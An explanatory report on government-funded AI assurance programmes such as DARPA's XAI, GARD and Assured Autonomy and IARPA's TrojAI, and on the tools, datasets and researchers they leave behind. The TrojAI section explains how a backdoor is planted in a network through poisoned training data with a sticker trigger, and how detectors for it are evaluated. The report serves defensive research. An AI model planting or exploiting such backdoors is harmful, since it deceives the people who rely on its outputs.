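# Tools, datasets and trained researchers left by fixed-term AI assurance programmes

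## What these programmes promise and what they hand over

Since the mid-2010s, governments have funded part of their research on reliable artificial intelligence through fixed-term programmes, which have a stated goal, a set end date and usually two or three phases. The goal is a technical result that the funder promises in its announcement, such as software that finds hidden backdoors in a neural network. Whether or not anyone reaches that goal, the programme leaves behind software, data, testing methods and students who have spent years training on the problem.

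Two American agencies usually fund research through fixed-term programmes. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the US military. Its programmes are finite and typically run in phases, according to DARPA's *Programs*. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is DARPA's younger counterpart for the US intelligence agencies. Its programmes usually last three to five years, according to IARPA's *Organization*.

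AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Safety engineers organise this evidence in an assurance case, which *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) describes as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence. The claim might be that an unmanned ship follows the rules for avoiding collisions, and the evidence might be test runs, simulations and proofs about its software. Components that learn from data make such a case harder to build, because their designers cannot fully predict how they will behave in a new situation.

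### Four different promises

Funders have promised four easily confused kinds of help with AI failures, such as a self-driving car's neural network mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) aimed to let people see why a network gave its answer. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), had in mind an end user who depends on a system's decisions and has to know when to trust them. An explanation doesn't prevent errors by itself, but it helps someone notice or expect them.

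A proof would establish that the car brakes for every input in a precisely described set. Neema noted that existing methods of this sort worked only for systems that do not learn, in well-understood surroundings, and that their validity depended on accurate models and test coverage. The goal of DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* was therefore "continual assurance", in which engineers give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it while the system runs.

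An attacker may also have caused the network to misread the sign. Putting stickers on a sign, or altering a digital image too slightly for a person to notice, can exploit a weakness that ordinary training leaves. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) studied defences against such deceptive inputs.

An attacker can plant a backdoor, or Trojan, in a network by tampering with its training data. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued in partnership with IARPA, gives the example of someone adding a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained network reads normal stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it misreads a real stop sign when somebody triggers the backdoor by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign. The teams TrojAI funded had to write software that inspects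 a trained network and returns the probability that it contains a backdoor. The Army Research Office expected some false alarms because, it acknowledged, networks can make the same sort of mistake without tampering.

Solving one of these problems only partly helps with the others. A proof about tiny changes to pixels does not cover a yellow square added to the image, and a network with no backdoor can still misclassify an image that contains a well-designed sticker.

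DARPA's two media forensics programmes fit loosely among AI assurance programmes, since they set out to detect signs of falsification in photographs, video and text rather than assure an AI system. But they had the same contractual form and faced the same problem of what to do with the tools when they ended.

### From the call to the end date

At DARPA, programme managers conceive, plan and oversee programmes. They typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses* once stated that a programme typically ends when its manager leaves. The person who knows a programme's outputs best may therefore leave just when someone else needs to take them over.

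The agency then publishes a call for proposals, called a "broad agency announcement". DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) shows the sequence for one programme. The agency met prospective bidders on 6 February 2019, posted the call on 12 February, took full proposals until 11 April and told bidders to budget for a start on 1 December. The universities, companies and laboratories that win such awards are called performers. GARD's performers were to work for 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. The task was to get harder with each phase, moving from single sensors to several at once, and then to mixtures of sound and image with defences that adapt.

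DARPA attached numbers to each phase. Let N be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The first score was the share of the lost accuracy that the defence wins back:

(M − P) / (N − P)

If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10% under attack, a defence would have to raise it above 34% to pass the phase 1 target of 0.3, and above 86% to pass the phase 3 target of 0.95. A second score divided the same gain, M − P, by the gain from an existing baseline defence. DARPA asked for a factor of 3 on images by the end, and a factor of 100 on sound and video. The factor of 100 is odd because even a perfect defence can only recover all of the lost accuracy, so a defence could exceed that factor only if the baseline recovered less than 1% of the loss.

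Funded teams did not evaluate their own work. A team that won an award to develop GARD defences could not also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios. *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019), the briefing for DARPA's second media forensics programme, describes the same separation between developers and evaluators and plans for an evaluation every eight months. XAI teams, by contrast, chose their own test problems in phase 1 and were to be tested on common ones only in phase 2.

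TrojAI used a sequestered test, in which researchers submitted software and an independent team ran it on its own machines, using data the researchers never saw. In the planned first stage, the software would have 24 hours to process 100 unseen networks, half of them with backdoors. The target was to close half the gap between random guessing and a perfect score. Such testing is expensive. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said test and evaluation made up a quarter of the agency's budget, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He added that IARPA decided every six months whether to continue funding each contract.

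A programme's end date can move. The Army Research Office planned TrojAI as a two-year effort. It started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more types of AI and the removal of backdoors as well as their detection (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The last step is transition, the handover of an output to an organisation that will use or maintain it. IARPA's *About Us* explains that the agency fields nothing itself and passes results to the intelligence agencies. DARPA makes most of its awards through the military services, which then help with transition, according to DARPA's *Contract Management*. Preparations can start before the research does. In 2019, Turek wanted bidders for SemaFor's integration work to show how they would approach "potential transition customers" and to give evidence of earlier handovers to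 defence or intelligence users. When SemaFor reached its final phase, DARPA announced a public catalogue of open-source tools and an open series of challenges on detecting AI-generated images. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) presents both as support for transition, but publishing a catalogue doesn't ensure that anyone will use the tools in it.

### Consortia and grants in Europe

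European governments have tended to share control of these programmes with the people who do the work. In France, Confiance.ai ("confiance" means trust) brought together nine companies, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, and four research organisations. One of the four, the technology institute IRT SystemX, ran it. The launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024, with €30 million from the state. The partners promised to deliver integrated pieces of technology every year and aimed to build a platform of software tools for putting AI into products whose failure could harm people or property.

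University laboratories joined through a separate call, the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), which set aside up to 20% of the budget for academic work. Laboratories submitted proposals of at most three pages, which a committee of the partners' representatives examined. Workshops with the industrial partners then settled the doctoral topics. For longer projects, IRT SystemX would employ the doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher and pay the laboratory for supervision. Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme was closer to ordinary academic funding, in which research councils give grants to universities.

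The French arrangement eases transition because the first users sit on the committee, but it also complicates any later count of users. Follow-on adoption means use by people or agencies that the original programme did not pay, so a Confiance.ai tool in a Renault factory does not qualify, even if Renault finds it useful.

### What remains, and what it needs

A lasting output is a toolkit, dataset, benchmark, evaluation method or trained person still available after a programme ends, though a download link alone does not make something available.

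A toolkit is a maintained collection of software that others can install and run. Machine-learning code depends on other libraries that change often, so it eventually stops working if nobody updates it. A toolkit therefore needs maintainers whose employer gives them time for the work. DARPA required the builder of GARD's testbed to maintain a library of published attacks and the programme's defences, but such a requirement ends with the contract.

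Datasets stay usable for longer, provided that they have a host and documentation. TrojAI's are unusual because each item is a whole trained network, either clean or with a backdoor. Outsiders can do little with these networks without knowing how each one was made. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes that information in its *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, which has entries for successive rounds, from image classifiers in June 2020 to large language models in April 2024.

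A benchmark adds a fixed task and a score to a dataset so that people can compare methods, and it needs entrants. IARPA had NIST run a public leaderboard for TrojAI partly to attract researchers from outside the programme. Fewer took part than the organisers had hoped, but Reese and colleagues add that researchers around the world used the datasets, so the data can evidently help people who never enter the competition.

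An evaluation method is easy to preserve, since a published description may be enough. Gunning, for example, proposed judging explanations by whether users found them clear, could predict what the system would do next, performed their own task better and trusted the system appropriately. If other researchers each invent their own method instead of using this one in their experiments, it survives only as a published description.

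The U.S. Army Research Office expected TrojAI to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. The senior researchers' time adds up to about two full-time posts, so much of the labour would fall to people still in training. Where they went afterwards depended on who was hiring, since a programme's budget does not fund later jobs. In March 2024, about six months before Confiance.ai ended, its partners announced plans for a foundation to look after the tools afterwards and for a master's course in trustworthy AI, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day*.

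The table sets the six American programmes beside Confiance.ai. Dates are those of the original schedule where it says "planned".

| Programme and funder | Dates | Stated goal | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Forensics (MediFor), DARPA | 2016–2020 | Assess the integrity of images and video automatically | Detection methods; evaluation tasks from NIST |
| Explainable AI (XAI), DARPA | 2017–2021 (planned) | Let users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems | Software toolkits; a psychological model of explanation (both planned) |
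| Assured Autonomy, DARPA | 2018–2022 (planned) | Give continual assurance of autonomous systems that learn | Public design and verification tools |
| GARD, DARPA | 48 months from December 2019 (planned) | Defend machine learning against broad classes of deceptive input | Armory testbed; Adversarial Robustness Toolbox; APRICOT image dataset; teaching material |
| TrojAI, IARPA | From 2020, extended in 2022 | Detect backdoors in finished AI systems before use | Detection software; public datasets of trained networks; leaderboard |
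| Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), DARPA | 48 months (planned); in its final phase in March 2024 | Detect falsified media, trace its source and judge its intent | Open-source catalogue; public detection challenges |
| Confiance.ai, French state and industry | 2021–2024 | Build a tool platform for trustworthy AI in critical products | Engineering method; catalogue of more than 60 software components |

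The founding documents differ on how much the tools, datasets and trained researchers were supposed to matter. For Confiance.ai, the tools were the stated goal. Gunning scheduled the delivery of XAI's toolkits nearly five years ahead, as a milestone alongside the research. DARPA made an evaluation framework one of GARD's three objectives, but named improved robustness as the most direct measure of success. Neither XAI nor GARD listed trained researchers as a deliverable, although both were bound to produce some. When a goal proves unattainable, funders and research teams also have a reason to point to the software instead. The toolkits, datasets and trained people may be the purpose of such a programme, a by-product of it, or a substitute for the result that the funder promised.

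## DARPA's Explainable AI programme and its toolkit

XAI ran from 2017 to 2021. In the 2016 call for proposals, Gunning set the goal of helping users understand, "appropriately trust" and manage AI systems. Appropriate trust is hard to achieve. An intelligence analyst who trusts every alert from an algorithm will pass on its false alarms, while one who trusts none of them gains nothing from the algorithm. Teams therefore had to get explanations out of a network and also show that people made better judgements with them.

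DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. In the briefing to bidders, Gunning put the cost of a team at $800,000 to $2 million a year. At that rate, eleven teams would cost $35 million to $88 million over four years. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that five teams worked on data analysis (such as picking out events in video), three on autonomous systems (such as simulated drones), and three on both. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and its partners, studied the psychology of explanation.

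Some developers changed how deep networks learn, so that the networks' internal features would correspond to things people recognise. Others built models that people can follow directly, such as causal models. A third approach was to treat a finished model as a black box, vary its input and infer from the output what the model relied on.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, gave the teams a template for a four-condition experiment for phase 1. Users did a task with the new system and its explanations, with the same system and no explanations, with partial explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. An explainable system might beat the ordinary one just by being more accurate, so to test the explanations themselves, experimenters compare the new system with and without them.

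### The managers' verdict

The programme's two successive managers and its chief evaluator helped write a 2021 retrospective. They had an interest in judging the programme favourably, but they reported several failures plainly.

DARPA asked the programme's psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that would predict how well a given explanation works, and then to check the predictions against the developers' results. The programme's managers called this "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation shapes the user's mental picture of a system, and how that picture affects performance and trust. These models don't make numerical predictions. A working computational model would have let developers discard poor explanations before recruiting people to try them.

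The managers also dropped the common test problems planned for phase 2 because they decided they would learn more from a variety of problems. That may well have been right for research, but without a shared task and score, nobody could rank the eleven teams' methods against one another. Gunning had hoped that some of the common problems might grow into an open international competition, but the programme left no XAI benchmark for outsiders to compete on.

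The programme also found no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and the managers judged that software that could adapt its explanations in this way was still far off.

The programme's most surprising positive finding was that an explanation method can also make a classifier more accurate. DARPA had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since deep networks tend to score best and are the hardest to explain. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* gives a counterexample, Guided Zoom, from the University of California, Berkeley, team. Guided Zoom compares the visual evidence behind a classifier's answer with the evidence the classifier learned from in training, and can then correct the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.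 These gains are modest and involve no user, so they bear on only part of the programme's goal.

A tool from Carnegie Mellon University helps a person look for backdoors in image classifiers. The team tried it on data from IARPA's TrojAI programme. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

### What 12,700 participants could show

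About 12,700 people took part in XAI's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

XAI did a lot of human testing by the standards of the field. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which only 128 reported a human study. But 85% of XAI's participants were unsupervised, and few people who do paid online tasks are intelligence analysts or drone operators, the users Gunning had in mind.

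One study did use professionals. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explains a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing examples of what the algorithm has learned. Radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This suggests they had learned something about how the algorithm behaves rather than just reading the scan.

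The overall findings support explanations less strongly than the managers' enthusiasm might suggest. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, according to Turek. But explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong. Turek also reports that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations, though more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

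The Naval Research Laboratory developed the Explanation Scoring System for the programme's final year to judge whether such studies were sound. It grades the design of a user study on the task and its domain, the explanations and the interface that presents them, the choice of users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A study that asks people whether they like an explanation, on a task so easy that nobody needs one, should score badly even if everyone likes it. A careful experiment should score well even if it finds that explanations made no difference. The score therefore indicates how far to believe a study's result, but it cannot replace the missing benchmark because it does not measure whether the explanation worked.

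The psychology team supplied much of the thinking behind these evaluations. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), treated people's performance in actual use as the final measure of success. Litman and colleagues (2018) set out methods for measuring the qualities Gunning had proposed, such as users' understanding and trust, and added the role of curiosity in prompting people to look for explanations. The team's members kept writing together after their contract ended, and the publication list in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* includes their joint work from 2023 on how to test such systems. The field has not settled on their methods, however. In 2025 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work on reusable designs for explanation experiments (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*).

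### XAITK and its upkeep

Gunning required the developers of the toolkits planned from the start to hand over source code, and strongly encouraged open-source licences. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the intended final delivery as a library of machine learning and interface modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use.

The programme produced the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). According to *XAITK* (2021), the toolkit was meant to gather the programme's results in one public place and help move the useful ones to organisations that wanted them. It combines a searchable repository of the teams' code, data, papers and reports with a common software framework, originally split into one package for analytics and one for autonomy. In such a framework, all methods share the same input and output formats, so a user can swap one method for another without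 rewriting the surrounding program.

Kitware, a software company that had been part of the Berkeley team, maintains xaitk-saliency, a package for explaining models that work on images. It is the part of the framework that is clearly still maintained. Kitware's *Release Notes* list 21 releases, up to version 0.14.1. The *xaitk-saliency* entry in DepScope, a software package index, shows version 0.14.2 in February 2026, with 377 downloads a week, and scores the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance but 3 out of 20 for popularity. XAITK's project page lists four Kitware employees responsible for the package and acknowledges funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, so its upkeep no longer depends on DARPA.

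The condition of the rest of XAITK is less certain. Its website still offered the repository in 2024, but the repository consists of independent contributions under their contributors' own licences, and being listed there doesn't keep research code running. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes XAITK simply as a platform for visual saliency and omits the autonomy framework, although xaitk-saliency does include a method for explaining agents that learn to play games.

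The software Kitware maintains is therefore much narrower than the library DARPA described, and it serves different people. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) names data scientists, researchers and machine learning practitioners as the software's main users, whereas DARPA meant the programme for the analyst or operator who has to act on a model's answer.

### A saliency map worked by hand

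A saliency map is a heat map that colours each region of an image according to how much it matters to a model's answer. The simplest way to make one is to hide parts of the image and record how the model's score changes.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "cat". A tester divides the photograph into nine tiles, covers one with a grey square and runs the classifier again to get a new score. The tester then uncovers that tile and repeats this for each of the others. The table shows invented results, with the drop from 0.90 in brackets.

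| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.88 (0.02) |
| Centre | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.60 (0.30) | 0.90 (0.00) |
| Bottom | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.91 (−0.01) |

Occlusion hides one tile of an image at a time and measures how the classifier's score changes. Hiding the top middle tile, which contains the cat's head, lowers the "cat" score by 0.55, so that tile gets the strongest colour. The centre tile, which contains the body, gets the next strongest. Hiding the bottom right tile raises the score slightly, so that tile counts as weak evidence against "cat". Real software slides a smaller square across the image to produce a finer map.

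The package also includes RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which hides many random parts of the image at once. In the formula that *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives, the importance of a pixel is

(1 / (N × p)) × the sum of sᵢ × mᵢ over all N masks

Here sᵢ is the model's score under mask i, mᵢ is 1 if that mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if not, and p is the average share of masks that leave a pixel visible. The formula in effect averages the scores from the masks that leave the pixel visible. In a picture with a cat on the left and a sofa on the right, the score for "cat" might be 0.90 with both visible, 0.80 with only the cat, 0.10 with only the sofa and 0 with neither. The cat's half then gets (0.90 + 0.80) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.85 and the sofa's half gets (0.90 + 0.10) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.50. The sofa's figure looks high because the cat is also visible in one of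 the two masks that show the sofa, so only the difference between regions is meaningful.

Both methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, which is useful when security rules or a contract keep its internals hidden. However, they take a lot of computing time. According to XAITK's documentation, RISE's developers used up to 8,000 masked copies of a single image.

Hu and colleagues used such maps to compare two models that detect objects in drone footage. The models made similar confident detections, but the maps suggested that one recognised pedestrians by their heads and feet and the other by their torsos. If the maps are right, they reveal a difference that an ordinary accuracy score would not.

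### Do the maps show what the model uses?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), published while XAI was still running, gave the best-known reason to doubt saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map which explains a model ought to change when the model does. They compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained copy filled with random numbers, and with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. The maps from some widely used methods changed little. Some also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using the model. A map that outlines a bird can therefore seem to explain the answer "bird" even if the network relied on something else.

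Not every method failed the 2018 paper's test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, contrasts Grad-CAM, whose maps changed a great deal under random weights, with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed. Both methods use a network's internals. The methods in xaitk-saliency use its outputs, which random weights would scramble, so their maps should change too. Hu and colleagues cite the 2018 paper when they warn that saliency maps can mislead, but its test is not the main reason to be wary of maps from their own package.

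Later researchers questioned the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and models trained to label one or the other, which gave a better idea of where a good map should point. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original experiments ignored whether a region counted for or against the answer, which may have skewed some results. It accepts that a good explanation should depend on the model, and disputes only that failing the test proves an explanation does not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems a fair conclusion.

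A harder problem, which also affects occlusion and RISE, is that nobody has the correct map to compare with. Researchers instead use indirect tests of faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model relies on. In the deletion test, they remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's score falls. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports areas between 0.66 and 0.94 for RISE on an industrial inspection dataset, depending on the network. Finer masks did not reliably help, and for one network they raised the area from 0.66 to 0.99.

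These tests can mislead because most training sets contain nothing like a photograph with a grey square in it. A score may fall because the picture has become strange, not because the hidden part mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels and how large the hidden patches are.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that reasonable tests can contradict each other. An auditor's choice of test therefore partly determines the result. For example, a photograph of two dogs might score 0.90 for "dog", with one map highlighting the whole of the left dog and another highlighting both heads. Keeping only the highlighted parts might give a score of 0.88 for the first map and 0.60 for the second, so the first is better if a good explanation should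 be enough on its own to support the answer. Removing the highlighted parts instead might give 0.87 for the first map, because the other dog is still visible, and 0.20 for the second. The second map is better by this test because removing what it highlights lowers the score more.

Practitioners still use saliency maps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) covers RISE for tissue images, but recommends reporting the mask settings, comparing the result with other methods, testing its faithfulness and checking it against regions that experts have marked. *Position* (2026) instead calls for researchers to work out what explainability is and what it is for before inventing more methods.

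The evidence on users is also mixed, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In an experiment with experts, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that those who saw saliency maps alongside other explanations were 81.7% accurate, compared with 75% for those who saw only the other explanations. There were few participants, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

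A bad saliency map may do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted a classifier's decisions after a training phase. Some participants trained with maps that marked whatever stood out visually in the image, regardless of the classifier, and they predicted worse than people who had no explanation. This result is more troubling because *Feature salience* (2026) found that several kinds of saliency map tend to follow what stands out in an image even when the task doesn't depend on it.

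## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and its verification tools

In August 2017, DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme, which sought guarantees for driverless vehicles, drones and other machines with components that learn from data (DARPA, 2017). A saliency map, by comparison, may help someone decide whether to trust one answer from a network, without guaranteeing anything about later answers.

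In the announcement, DARPA explained why it did not want to rely on trials. Showing that a driverless car has no more accidents per thousand miles than a human driver might take millions of trials over several decades. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials needed, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare, disastrous events.

Continual assurance, the goal Neema set, also draws on evidence from vehicles in use. For example, engineers might show that an undersea vehicle's camera software recognises pipelines in clear water without testing it in muddy water. Because nobody can test every condition in advance, the vehicle carries a monitor, a program that compares incoming images with those from the tests. If they differ too much, the vehicle slows down or turns back, and the engineers use the new data to revise their safety argument.

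### The demonstrations

DARPA planned to end the programme in 2022. The Pentagon's test office still listed it as current in May of that year, with William Martin rather than Neema as its lead. DARPA's detailed public account of the demonstrations, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), covers tests on three kinds of vehicle after the first 18 months, so it shows what the tools could do before the later phases.

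Boeing tested the tools on a small aircraft as it taxied. The software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the testers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle. The vehicle's software sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and obstacles, and HRL had computer-checked proofs of some of its mathematical properties. Northrop Grumman, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania sent an undersea vehicle to inspect equipment on the sea floor without a map. The vehicle finished the inspection in one mission, though such work would usually take several.

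These demonstrations show that the tools could work on real vehicles, but not how reliably, because DARPA gave no failure rates. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase was meant to extend the tools to larger systems, more hazards and changing surroundings.

### What the main tools do

Scenic is a programming language for describing situations. An engineer might write that an aircraft starts within 8 metres of the centreline, between 6 am and 6 pm, and Scenic generates scenes that fit the description. VerifAI runs each scene in a simulator and measures how close the system came to breaking a rule. It can use those measurements to choose the next scene, which finds failures faster than picking scenes at random. Neither tool can prove that no failures remain.

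NNV and Marabou can prove that a neural network obeys a rule, at least for a network on its own and a precisely described range of inputs. NNV works through the network in order, calculating for each layer a set that contains every output the layer could produce. Marabou turns the problem into a list of constraints and searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it establishes that no such input exists, the rule holds.

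A neural network that steers a vehicle affects its own later inputs, so a small error can grow over time. Verisig, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania, checks the network and the vehicle's motion together.

KeYmaera X proves properties of a mathematical model of a machine, and its companion tool ModelPlex produces a monitor that checks whether the real machine still behaves like the model. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² or more will stop within 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. On ice it might brake at only 3 m/s² and need about 67 metres. The proof is still correct for the model, but it no longer applies to the car. A monitor can detect the mismatch and trigger a fallback, provided there is still enough room for the fallback to work.

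The programme also produced software for writing and managing assurance cases. Engineers use it to record which test, proof or monitor supports each safety claim, so they can see which claims to review when a monitor detects something unexpected.

Some of this work predates the programme. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced KeYmaera X in 2015. Marabou appeared in 2019 but grew out of Reluplex, a 2017 method for checking neural networks. The main papers on Scenic, VerifAI, Verisig and NNV came out in 2019 and 2020, during the programme, but the programme was not the only funder. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), which uses Scenic and VerifAI, also lists the National Science Foundation, another DARPA programme and Toyota as supporters.

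### A correct proof that is too weak to use

A very small network shows why proofs about networks are hard. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Only one of the two differences can be positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂ and never exceeds 1. Suppose a safety rule requires y to stay below 1.5. The network satisfies this rule, and a verification tool has to prove it.

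The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is sound, meaning the true value never falls outside it. But 2 is above 1.5, so the tool has to return "unknown". The method does not account for the fact that the two ReLUs depend on the same inputs and cannot both be large at once.

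A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formula for this line, which for a quantity z between −1 and 1 comes to (z + 1) / 2. The upper limit on y is then

(x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) / 2 = 1

Here the inputs cancel out and the limit is exact, but usually it is not. At z = 0 the line is 0.5 too high, and such errors accumulate in a network with many layers.

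The tool can also divide the inputs into smaller ranges. Cutting each input's range at 0.5 gives four cases. When both inputs are below 0.5, or both above it, each ReLU gives at most 0.5, so the sum is at most 1. When one input is above 0.5 and the other below, one ReLU gives at most 1 and the other gives 0. The sum is therefore at most 1 in every case, and even the method that needs the least computation can prove the rule. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, combines straight-line limits with this kind of splitting and checks tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

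Halving the range of every input in a small colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, would produce more than 10⁹⁰⁰ cases. Tools can instead split the problem by whether each ReLU is on or off, but a network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good tools rule out nearly all of these without examining each one. The verification problem is still NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

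Loose limits get much looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two processors and used the least computationally intensive method for part of the calculation. The resulting limits were off by about 2.5 for a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by about 750 for one with six. Memory is also a constraint, because a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.

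### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

Fremont and colleagues applied Scenic and VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a conventional controller then steers. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

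Boeing gave the researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, a trained network without describing its training images, so they did not know where its weaknesses might be. After learning how Boeing had trained it, they trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. Their published figures come from this second round.

The tests ran in the X-Plane flight simulator. A Scenic program varied the plane's starting position and angle, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Since the plane could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course, the researchers relaxed Boeing's rule to require the plane to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

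It managed this in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and failed about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. Its poor results on clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the runway was easy to see. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

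They also reran the failures with the plane's true position in place of the network's estimates. The plane passed every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller. They then trained new versions of the network on images from Scenic, using the same number that Boeing had used.

| Version of the network | Runs that met the relaxed rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
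| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection, and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. When the researchers further trained the network with the 82% success rate, adding images of the intersection lowered that rate to 73%, while adding the same number of general images raised it to 85%.

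Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype. The study is good evidence that the tools help engineers find and explain failures. It does not provide the assurance DARPA wanted because its runs were simulated, and DARPA had said in 2017 that simulated runs were a weak guide to rare disasters.

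Other researchers have also used TaxiNet as a test case. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) used a 24-layer version with simplified models of the controller and the aircraft. It aimed to identify the conditions the network's estimates would have to meet for the whole system to be safe, which avoids analysing the network itself.

### The annual competition

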